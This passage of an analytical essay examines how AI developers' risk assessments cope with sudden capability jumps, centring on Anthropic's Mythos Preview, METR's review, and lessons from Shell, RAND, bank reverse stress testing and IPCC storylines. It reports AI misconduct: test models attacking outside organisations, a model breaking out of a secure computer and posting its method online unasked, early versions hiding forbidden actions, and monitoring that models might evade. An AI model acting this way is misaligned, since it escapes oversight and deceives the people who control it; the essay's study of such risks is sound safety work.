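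Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities jumped relative to time, but outsiders can't tell whether they also jumped relative to inputs, because Anthropic has not published how much computing power or how many training episodes went into the model. Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to particular research advances. If those advances got more capability out of the same effort and computing power, the jump would count against Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity, though it might not if Anthropic also made the model much larger.

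### Scores that rose by different amounts

An index score of 161 describes the average of many skills, and the gains on individual tests were uneven.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark | 67% | 83% |
| Writing a compiler, share of complex tests passed | 66% | 77% |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34-fold | 52-fold |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, points | 21.0 | 30.9 |
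| One of Anthropic's internal research suites | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, an older cybersecurity benchmark, ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the test. Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem with five key insights to rediscover. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. But on one automated biology test, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

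Another research task is to make a piece of low-level code run faster. With the standard tools, Mythos Preview sped the code up 399-fold and Opus 4.6 sped it up 190-fold. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold with an experimental set of tools. On this task, better tools added more capability than a new generation of model did, and assessors who looked only for new models would have missed that gain.

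### Why Anthropic ruled out AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic had to decide whether AI had caused the bend, because its policy is concerned with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. It gave four reasons for concluding that it had not found such a loop.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who made the advances, who said they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that this is also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

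It also pointed out that the slope ratio is backward-looking, because any acceleration in building Mythos Preview would have come from older models. Nobody could yet observe how Mythos Preview would affect the development of its successors. This is a fair reason not to attribute the bend to the new model, but it also means that the test can detect a feedback loop only one generation late. By October, METR had found that Anthropic's pace of development was roughly double that of a year earlier, although this does not show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

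The third reason concerned productivity. Staff who answered an informal poll thought, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replied that research also needs computing power for experiments, and estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. Doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take a gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold.

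Anthropic does not give its formula, but in a simple version the speed of progress would equal productivity raised to a power e. If it takes a fortyfold productivity gain to double the speed of progress, then 40ᵉ = 2 and e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times. If e were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the speed of progress, and the model would meet the numerical part of the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on one number that outsiders can't check.

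Finally, Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found the contributions smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only these reports, so it would not have found contributions that everyone had overlooked.

The company also surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed them with the respondents, as they had in February, but this time it did not follow up with them. Most of its automated research tests were too easy to help with the assessment. The company relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer,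 who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model. Anthropic held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Anthropic's reasons are fairly persuasive about a feedback loop in April. They matter less to whether the February assessment was still valid, because safeguards fall just as far behind when human researchers cause a jump as when AI does.

### Were February's conditions met?

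Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview contradicts the February Risk Report's claim that progress is gradual. The company described a "striking leap" in scores and called the model a larger jump than most previous releases.

That claim had two fivefold conditions, one on reinforcement-learning episodes and one on pretraining. Outsiders can't tell whether the model met either, and the research advances could have produced the jump even if it met neither.

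The alignment audit's allowance of three months' progress beyond Opus 4.6 is easier to judge. At 15.7 points a year, three months' progress is about 4 points, and Mythos Preview gained about 8. The index measures general capability, not just reasoning, but a gain twice the allowance very probably met the condition.

A condition had been met that required Anthropic to investigate further, and it did, but the reason it gave was its policy's broader rule on releasing a "significantly more capable" model. February's list therefore pointed to the right weakness in the argument, but there is no public evidence that any item on it set the timetable.

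### The April update

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers only the risk that Mythos Preview might act on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The company separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt such actions and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It then applied both estimates to six possible routes to harm, such as secretly weakening safety research or poisoning the training data of later models.

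The February assessment had used the good record of earlier models as evidence about the next one. In April, Anthropic gave this continuity argument less weight because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases. It kept the argument because it thought Mythos Preview still resembled its predecessors in the parts of development that matter most for alignment, but it redacted some of the detail that would let readers judge the resemblance.

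Other evidence also became weaker. Anthropic had deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not easily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But it had run those experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model, and said this significantly limited its confidence that the results applied to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic still rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. Both can be true because risk depends on how often a model attempts harmful actions and how likely those attempts are to succeed. If a new model attempts them half as often as the old one, but each attempt is three times as likely to succeed, the risk is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5 times what it was. Staff also gave Mythos Preview more freedom because it was more reliable, which increased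 the harm that a rare failure could do.

The wording of the April rating does not show how much the risk had grown since February, when Anthropic rated it "very low but not negligible". Anthropic could have used the April wording whether the probability had tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% or risen by a tenth.

The update ends with two short sections on the future. The first is about observations that could change the assessment, but it lists none. Anthropic writes that alignment depends closely on the details of fine-tuning, so its conclusions do not automatically extend even to similar later models. It says that "many findings" could make key parts of the assessment inapplicable, and that it is "likely" to repeat its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result. Anthropic was probably more honest in April than in February's table about how little can be concluded about a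 new model from an old assessment, but it gave readers nothing specific to check.

In the second section, Anthropic said it would probably rate the risk higher if a much more capable model had the same inclinations as Mythos Preview. Safeguards therefore had to improve faster than before just to keep risk from rising. The company saw an achievable path to this for the kinds of misbehaviour it had already found. Three days after publication, it amended the text to clarify that this did not cover all future alignment risks.

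### Opus 4.7 and the later models

A slope ratio measured at the newest model can't distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. If progress had returned to the old rate right after April, Anthropic would have made sixteen months of progress in the twelve months to the following February, and the ratio from Opus 4.6 would have fallen from 4.3 to about 1.3. If the pace had quadrupled for good, the ratio would have stayed at 4.3. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

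Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was the first evidence of whether the jump would carry over to other models. It fell on the old trend, which suggests that the jump had not yet extended beyond Mythos Preview, but nine days is too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much with developing Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also scored below Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's own rule for the slope-ratio test would exclude it.

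Opus 4.7 made progress look smooth to people outside Anthropic. The model they could buy was exactly on trend, while Anthropic's staff and a few partners were using one about four months ahead. A government that followed only public releases would have had no reason to shorten its assessment period that spring.

In June, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one new model. It rated their alignment risk "very low", though the system card's summary listed it as "low" until Anthropic corrected the error on 25 June. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

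| Assessment in 2026 | Strongest model covered | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| February Risk Report | Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April update | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June system card | Mythos 5 | "Very low" |
| August Risk Report | Model 2 | "Low" |

The August Risk Report came out ten days short of six months after the February one. It describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including two unreleased ones. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and staff used it heavily to write software and produce training data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company did not consider Model 2 as big a leap as Mythos Preview.

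The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how far a model could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi guesses that the index understates the model's ability, perhaps because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without a full range of general skills. If so, a slope-ratio test based on the index would miss a gain in research ability, which could start a feedback loop.

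Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low" four months after the jump, and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Three of its models had attacked outside organisations during internal tests. Anthropic thought its individual claims still supported a rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. thezvi agrees with the choice but has less faith in the claims than Anthropic does. In the evaluation that led to the attacks, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

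Anthropic judged that AI's automation of research had not yet doubled the pace of progress, but its confidence in this had also fallen again, and its own index was by then accelerating. METR later thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### METR's October review

On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published their review of the August report's section on misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

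The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had not run their own tests or had the wider access that the company later promised to outside evaluators. They changed some wording after comments from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions. A reviewer with more access might have found stronger safeguards or more problems.

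METR's reasoning makes sudden jumps more important. Monitoring that nobody can get past may keep the next model safe too, but if a model is safe because it is not yet good enough at hiding what it does, the reassurance lasts only until it improves. Anthropic made a similar point in April when it wrote that Mythos Preview struggled with subtlety, though less than earlier models had. In October, after four rounds of assessment that year, the company's rating still depended mainly on its models' limited ability to hide what they do, a limit that a sudden jump would remove.

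### Whether the process adapted or only caught up

Anthropic handled much of this well. It saw the jump coming during training, reviewed the model before staff used it widely, and did not put it on general sale. Its policy requires a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and it published that analysis on the day it announced the model, so readers did not have to wait for the next full report. It also gave less weight to an argument that the jump had weakened, and said openly that it was less confident. Someone who had written a single five-year assessment in February would have had no such routine for correcting it.

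The decision to withhold Mythos Preview did the most to protect the public, but Anthropic says its policy did not require it. The company withheld the model mainly because of the model's cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's Risk Reports do not rate the risk of cyberattacks, an omission that thezvi finds odd. The company's judgement worked well here, but a company with worse judgement, or with a competitor about to release a similar model, could have sold the model while following the same policy.

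The process was late for internal use. All of the severe incidents Anthropic describes involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview, which it had tested internally and shared with some outside users. During a test, a simulated user told one of these versions to break out of a secure computer and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions took an action they seemed to recognise as forbidden, then tried to hide it. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also found mistakes that a 24-hour review had missed and that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and trust its monitoring too much.

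Anthropic could reasonably reply that it learned many of these things only because people were using the model. An assessment finished before 24 February would have lacked the evidence from six weeks of real work, and might have been more reassuring than the one published in April. But the company already suspected that the model was unusual, so staff could have used it under tighter restrictions in the meantime.

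On balance, the record supports short assessment periods better than it supports the lists of conditions that go with them. Renewing the assessment corrected the published account of risk within six weeks. The conditions covered what had gone wrong, but Anthropic acted because of signs in training that were not on the public list. The company was also fortunate that the jump was in cybersecurity, where skill shows up in tests. A jump in skill at hiding misbehaviour might not show up, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the difference.

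Anthropic's August report has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, so February's 24-hour review seems to have become part of a regular process. The assessment still covers only models that existed on 15 July, and thezvi would have liked it to consider the risks of later ones too. If staff had started using a model with another Mythos-sized jump in capability on 16 July, the August report would not have covered it, and readers would have had to rely on the 30-day rule to hear about it.

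## How scenario planning and stress testing treat unlikely, severe cases

Anthropic's February report listed events that would cast doubt on its conclusions, but it did not commit the company to a particular response to any of them. Oil companies, water agencies, banks and climate scientists have dealt with events that past trends don't predict for much longer than AI developers have, and they have found several ways to prepare for a severe case before anyone agrees on how likely it is.

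### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

In 1965 the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead, with the first year in detail and the next five in outline. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the company came to distrust it. Pierre Wack, who ran the division that produced Shell's scenarios from 1971 to 1981, thought managers had unconsciously designed the system for a world of "more of the same". Six years was also too short for a company whose projects took so long to build. Shell tried studies of the year 2000, then asked a dozen of its businesses to look 15 years ahead. Both exercises suggested that oil would soon become scarce enough for sellers to control the price.

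Looking further ahead did not by itself help managers decide. The planners first drew up four scenarios for the whole group. One continued the existing trend, and the other three involved higher taxes in the oil-producing countries, slow economic growth, or more coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could not use them. Wack concluded that his team had presented raw uncertainty and given managers no basis for judging it.

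The planners then studied what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would gain more from raising prices than from pumping more oil. Saudi Arabia could pump far more, but it would earn more than its government could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the money, and demand for imports was growing faster every year. Wack called the coming price rise "predetermined", meaning that its causes had already happened. He compared it to high water in towns on the lower Ganges, which anyone can predict several days ahead after heavy rain upstream.

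In September 1972, Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two groups. In one group, a supply crisis came in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate prices. In the other, there was enough oil for everyone, and the main purpose was to show managers what they would have to believe to expect this. One of these scenarios required three "miracles", including large discoveries in every oil province at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance of success. If there were five provinces and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. An AI risk assessor could apply the same technique to gradual progress by listing everything that would have to be true for progress to stay gradual until the next report.

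Managers found the presentation interesting, but at most a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on it. The next year, the planners made the crisis their central case. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. They chose these periods to fit Shell's investments, whether or not anyone could forecast that far. A new oil facility usually took five years to bring into service, and its cost took 15 years to pay off. An AI company could similarly base one of its assessment periods on the safeguard that takes longest to build.

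The oil embargo came in October 1973, about two years before the date in the scenarios. Shell had also warned the governments of the main importing countries, and its planners had concluded that those governments would react only after the event. Wack was judging his own work, and he admits that the embargo itself convinced any managers who still had doubts. strategy+business notes that most companies struggle to base real decisions on the futures they imagine.

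Shell's planners had found that the crisis was almost certain when most people thought it remote, so their success is weaker evidence about tail scenarios than its fame suggests. The same can happen in AI. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, so its effect on the public record was predetermined in Wack's sense, although outsiders could not see the cause. But Shell's experience gives little guidance on a jump that really has only a 2% chance of happening.

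### Testing one plan in hundreds of futures

Wack later thought that even six scenarios were far too many for managers to use. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, use computers to examine hundreds or thousands of scenarios in a method called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as running the usual analysis backwards. The analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast and calculate how it performs under many combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan, and test it again.

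In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, wrote a 25-year plan that took no account of climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the cost of imported water, the success of the agency's recycling and other conditions. The agency counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

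Costs were high when three conditions occurred together: rain and snow decreased by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into underground stores decreased by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. The plan worked fairly well unless all three happened, so an analyst who varied one assumption at a time could have missed the danger.

RAND then tested a version of the plan in which the agency compared supply with demand every five years and took further measures if the gap passed a set limit. With the same early investments as before, the number of failures fell to about 30. Adding some recycling and water storage reduced it to 25, and the agency chose that version. These results come from a computer model, but they support the idea behind short assessment periods, as long as each review has a trigger and a response. Water shortages of this kind develop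 over years, which gives the agency a large advantage over an AI company.

The 120 failures are sets of assumptions under which the plan fails, so they do not mean it has a 60% chance of failure. The analysts consider probabilities later, when they ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to another. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. RAND varied 17 uncertain numbers and found two that mattered most for taxpayers: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay.

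The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay none of those losses, and had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. If Congress paid almost any other share, the guarantee would save them money, and Congress renewed it. Gradual progress could be a similar assumption in an AI assessment, reasonable enough that no one comments on it even though the conclusion depends entirely on it.

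Whether a severe case affects the final plan depends on how the analysts compare plans. Suppose an AI company can build a safeguard early or wait, with these costs in three futures:

| Plan | Slow progress | Progress on trend | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build early | £50 million | £50 million | £60 million |
| Wait | nothing | £10 million | £500 million |

Waiting is cheaper in two of the three futures, so a company that wants the plan that does best in most futures will wait. It could instead compare regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. Waiting has a regret of £440 million if there is a jump, while building early never has a regret above £50 million, so a company that wants to keep its largest regret small will build early.

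It would do so even if the jump had one chance in a million, because it ignores probability. If the other two futures are equally likely, building early saves money on average only when the chance of a jump is above about 9%. Companies that use regret in this way will keep considering unlikely, severe scenarios, but they may also spend a great deal on some that are too unlikely to justify it.

The jump also has to be among the futures tested. If analysts let the pace of progress vary between half and twice the trend, even a million runs will not include a model that arrives two years early. People who use robust decision making know about this difficulty. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) applied the method to coastal flooding and note that rare but very damaging floods have been hard to include in investment decisions because so much about them is uncertain.

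### Starting from the failure of a bank

Under UK rules that date back to December 2010, banks have to run reverse stress tests, in which a bank supposes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. In an ordinary stress test, the bank starts with a bad event, such as a recession, and calculates its losses.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, enforces the *Reverse Stress Testing* rule. Under this rule, a bank must identify a range of circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the bank is prepared to accept, it must take effective measures to prevent or reduce that risk.

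Staff have to describe the failure before they estimate its likelihood, which makes it harder to leave out a tail scenario just because it seems remote. They may still decide that it is too unlikely to act on, but a supervisor can then see the estimate and dispute it.

The PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2015) defines failure as the point at which markets lose confidence in a bank and it can no longer do business, for example because most of the firms it trades with refuse to deal with it. This can happen well before the bank runs out of money. The bank must also consider how much time it would have to react when it chooses preventive measures. A plan to raise new capital within three months is of little use if customers can withdraw their deposits in three days.

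Reverse stress testing, the search for what could cause a bank to fail, has no time horizon of its own, and banks fit it into their normal planning. According to Mondaq's *The UK’s banking regulator sets out its supervisory expectations*, banks plan their capital over three to five years and run stress tests at least once a year. The Financial Services Authority's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* explains that supervisors in other countries have adopted reverse stress testing to differing extents.

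A bank can still comply with the rule without learning much. Its staff can choose a cause so far-fetched that they can dismiss it, and they can't work back to a cause that nobody has thought of. AI companies would be tempted to choose far-fetched causes too, and they would have no supervisor who could compare them with decades of failed companies.

### Severe cases without a probability

Climate scientists sometimes keep a severe case in their assessments without putting a number on its likelihood. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, did this for sea level in its 2021 report. If emissions stay very high, it expects average sea level to rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, compared with the years around 2000. But it cannot rule out a rise of nearly 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, because scientists don't understand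 well enough how ice sheets break up.

The IPCC calls an unlikely, severe case a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline. It describes a chain of physical events that could lead to the outcome, such as floating ice shelves breaking up early and exposing tall ice cliffs that then collapse. Someone planning a car park by the sea can use the likely range of sea-level rise, while the designers of a nuclear power station can check whether it would survive a rise of 2 metres. The time horizon also matters, because much of the danger appears only after 2100.

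The August Risk Report says that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. To turn this remark into a full storyline, Anthropic would have to add a cause, a size and a date. For example, a new training method might produce a model six months ahead of the trend, and staff might start using it before outsiders have reviewed it. A safety team could test its plans against this storyline without agreeing on how likely it is.

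| Method | How planners choose the period | Use of probabilities | How a severe case gets in | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell's scenarios | By the life of an investment, 5 to 15 years | Very little | Study of what the main players want | Whether to keep expanding |
| Robust decision making | By the life of the plan, 25 years for the water agency | At the end, to compare plans | A wide enough range of assumptions | The plan, and triggers for later action |
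| Reverse stress testing | By the bank's planning cycle | After staff describe the failure | Working back from failure | Preventive measures or the business plan |
| IPCC storylines | By how slowly the climate changes, to 2100 and beyond | No precise figure | A physical cause that scientists can't rule out | Safety margins in long-lived structures |

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenario planning, but few researchers have tested whether it helps. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments, all on students. Two of these measured confidence, which fell in one and rose in the other.

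Phadnis and colleagues ran their own studies with transport experts, who judged real investments over a 30-year period before and after a day of work on scenarios. In one study, the experts changed about 70% of their judgements, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. In another, the share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65% to 50%. The studies had no comparison group, and nobody could check whether the new judgements were more accurate. Still, an organisation that expected surprises would want a shift towards flexible plans.

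After working through a single scenario, the experts who had been most certain at the start changed only about 36% of their judgements, compared with roughly 70% for the others. If the same is true in AI companies, a scenario about a sudden jump will have the least effect on the people who are most certain that progress is gradual.

Imagining the future in detail can also make forecasts worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts about Canada's future when Quebec was considering independence. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. After they worked through many detailed routes to each outcome, the total rose to 158%. It reached 209% among experts who draw on many different ideas, who usually forecast best. When the experts adjusted their figures to add up to 100% again,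 they were less accurate than before the exercise. They had raised their probabilities for events that did not happen (Econlib, 2006).

Vivid stories can seem more likely than they are because each new detail makes the story easier to picture, even though added detail can only make it less likely. For example, a race between two countries that follows the theft of a model by spies can't be more probable than a race between them for any reason. If an assessor asks staff to imagine ten kinds of jump in turn and adds up their probability estimates, the total will probably be much too high.

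Tetlock's result weakens the case for tail scenarios less than it seems to, because accuracy scores depend very little on how well forecasters judge unlikely events. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If an event has a 2% chance, a forecaster who always gives it 0% scores 0 when it doesn't happen and 2 when it does, for an average of 0.0400. A forecaster who correctly gives it 2% averages 0.0392. Thousands of such questions might not reveal so small a difference, even though only the second forecaster would have a reason to prepare for the event.

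The best experiment suggests that training can limit the harm. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, which took about 45 minutes. Some learned to imagine more possible futures, avoid predicting too much change, and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. They forecast world events better than people with no training. Others, who learned to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, did better still. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, close to the length of a short AI assessment period, but they concerned ordinary politics rather than catastrophes.

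An assessor can use both kinds of training for separate tasks. Detailed scenarios are good for finding out how a plan would fail, but the record of past jumps is a better starting point than scenarios for estimating how likely a jump is.

Organisations don't always act even on good scenarios. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), who support scenario planning, introduce several recent studies of it in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. One examined the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies had published. Many companies treated the scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some could point to a change in their investments or risk management. Their assumptions also differed so much that they could choose favourable futures without investors noticing.

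Another study examined NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose director asked for a 20-year strategy in 2005. A team of unconventional thinkers from outside the leadership wrote scenarios that included commercial spaceflight. The centre's leaders rejected them at a retreat in 2006, many because they thought private companies were unlikely to send people into space. They wrote their own scenarios based on the centre's traditional role, though some of the rejected ideas later influenced the centre. The leaders' expertise and long record of success made it harder for them to take commercial spaceflight seriously. An AI company whose forecasts have been right for several years might have the same difficulty with a scenario that contradicts them.

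### AI 2027 and its critics

Official AI scenarios for 2030 treat rapid change as one path among several, but *AI 2027* makes it the main case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario with four co-authors in April 2025. In its month-by-month story, a fictional American company automates programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the company slows down in time to keep control.

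Kokotajlo and his co-authors said from the start that the story was closer to their single most likely course of events than to their median forecast, which was somewhat later. The most likely date and the median can be years apart. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely year but still probably wrong. At the end of 2025 the group published a new model that moved their forecast for the automation of programming several years later. In early 2026 they judged that measurable progress during 2025 had been about two-thirds as fast as in the story.

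The blogger titotal, a physicist, criticised the forecasting model behind the original dates. In one version of the model, each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete took 10% less time than the last, as on the OECD's accelerating path, so task length reached infinity by a fixed date. Even a much lower starting point can't delay any target beyond that date, so the assumed curve determines much of the forecast before any data are entered.

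Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025. They expect AI to take decades to change most of the economy, because organisations adopt new technology slowly even when it works well. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than build policy around one feared future. Their argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals and law firms but weaker for AI companies, since Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it.

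In late 2025, members of both groups wrote an article about what they agreed on, including that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They still disagreed about how likely it was, but, as in robust decision making, they could agree on a response without settling that first.

### A reverse stress test of a six-month assessment

The banks' method is the easiest of the four to apply to a short AI assessment. Suppose a hypothetical company publishes an assessment on 1 January and relies on it until 30 June. Its models do much of its programming, and its main safeguard is a monitoring system that flags suspicious actions.

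Staff first define failure as a point some way before the disaster itself, as with a bank. The company has failed when it can no longer show that its monitoring would catch a model trying to do harm.

They then ask how large a jump would cause this. Suppose their tests suggest that the monitoring works for models up to ten months ahead of the January ones, at the usual pace of progress. Ordinary progress will use up six of those months by the end of June. A jump on 1 January would have to exceed ten months' progress to defeat the monitoring at once, but on 30 June a jump of just over four months would be enough, which is about the size of the jump with Mythos Preview.

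The company also needs time to respond. Suppose it takes one month to recognise a jump and three more to build and test better monitoring, while ordinary progress continues. If the jump comes t months after 1 January, the largest one that the company can absorb is

10 − t − 1 − 3 = 6 − t months of progress.

| Date of the jump | Largest jump the company can absorb |
|---|---|
| 1 January | 6 months |
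| 1 March | 4 months |
| 1 May | 2 months |
| 30 June | none |

A jump like the one in April 2026 would therefore defeat the monitoring if it came in the last two-thirds of the assessment period, after 1 March. A doubling in the pace of progress would also defeat it, because four months at double speed bring eight months of progress, as much as a four-month jump followed by four ordinary months. A doubling is the less remote danger, since METR has already found one at Anthropic.

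Staff estimate the likelihood only at this stage. A rough base rate from the Epoch Capabilities Index puts it at about 6% for the four exposed months. That figure is very uncertain, and it doesn't account for the possibility of a lasting change of pace. But if the company will accept only a 1% chance of losing its main safeguard, it has good reason to act.

The company could shorten the assessment period to three months. If every renewal restored the full ten-month margin, the company would be exposed to a four-month jump for one month in three instead of two. But rewriting the assessment doesn't by itself improve the monitoring, and if the company does nothing else, it will record a smaller margin each time.

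Faster engineering would also help. If the company could build better monitoring in one month instead of three, a four-month jump would be dangerous only after 1 May.

The quickest response is to restrict the new model. The company could decide in January that if a model is more than two months ahead of the trend, a person must approve its important actions until the monitoring has passed new tests. It could apply this rule within a day and then do the slower work on monitoring. The rule would make the new model less useful for several months, sometimes because of a false alarm.

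The restriction works only if the company has warning before staff start using the model. A sharp rise in computing power or training episodes would warn it before training begins, and tests partway through training could reveal a jump that came from a better method. Anthropic had signs of this kind with Mythos Preview.

These signs might not reveal a model that had become much better at hiding what it does while its other skills stayed on trend. Recognising the jump could then take until the end of the period or longer, instead of the month allowed, and the calculation would no longer give a safe size of jump. The company should therefore test this skill separately before deploying each new model, by having the model try to slip harmful actions past the monitoring. It should restrict any model that does much better than the last one, whatever its score on the index.
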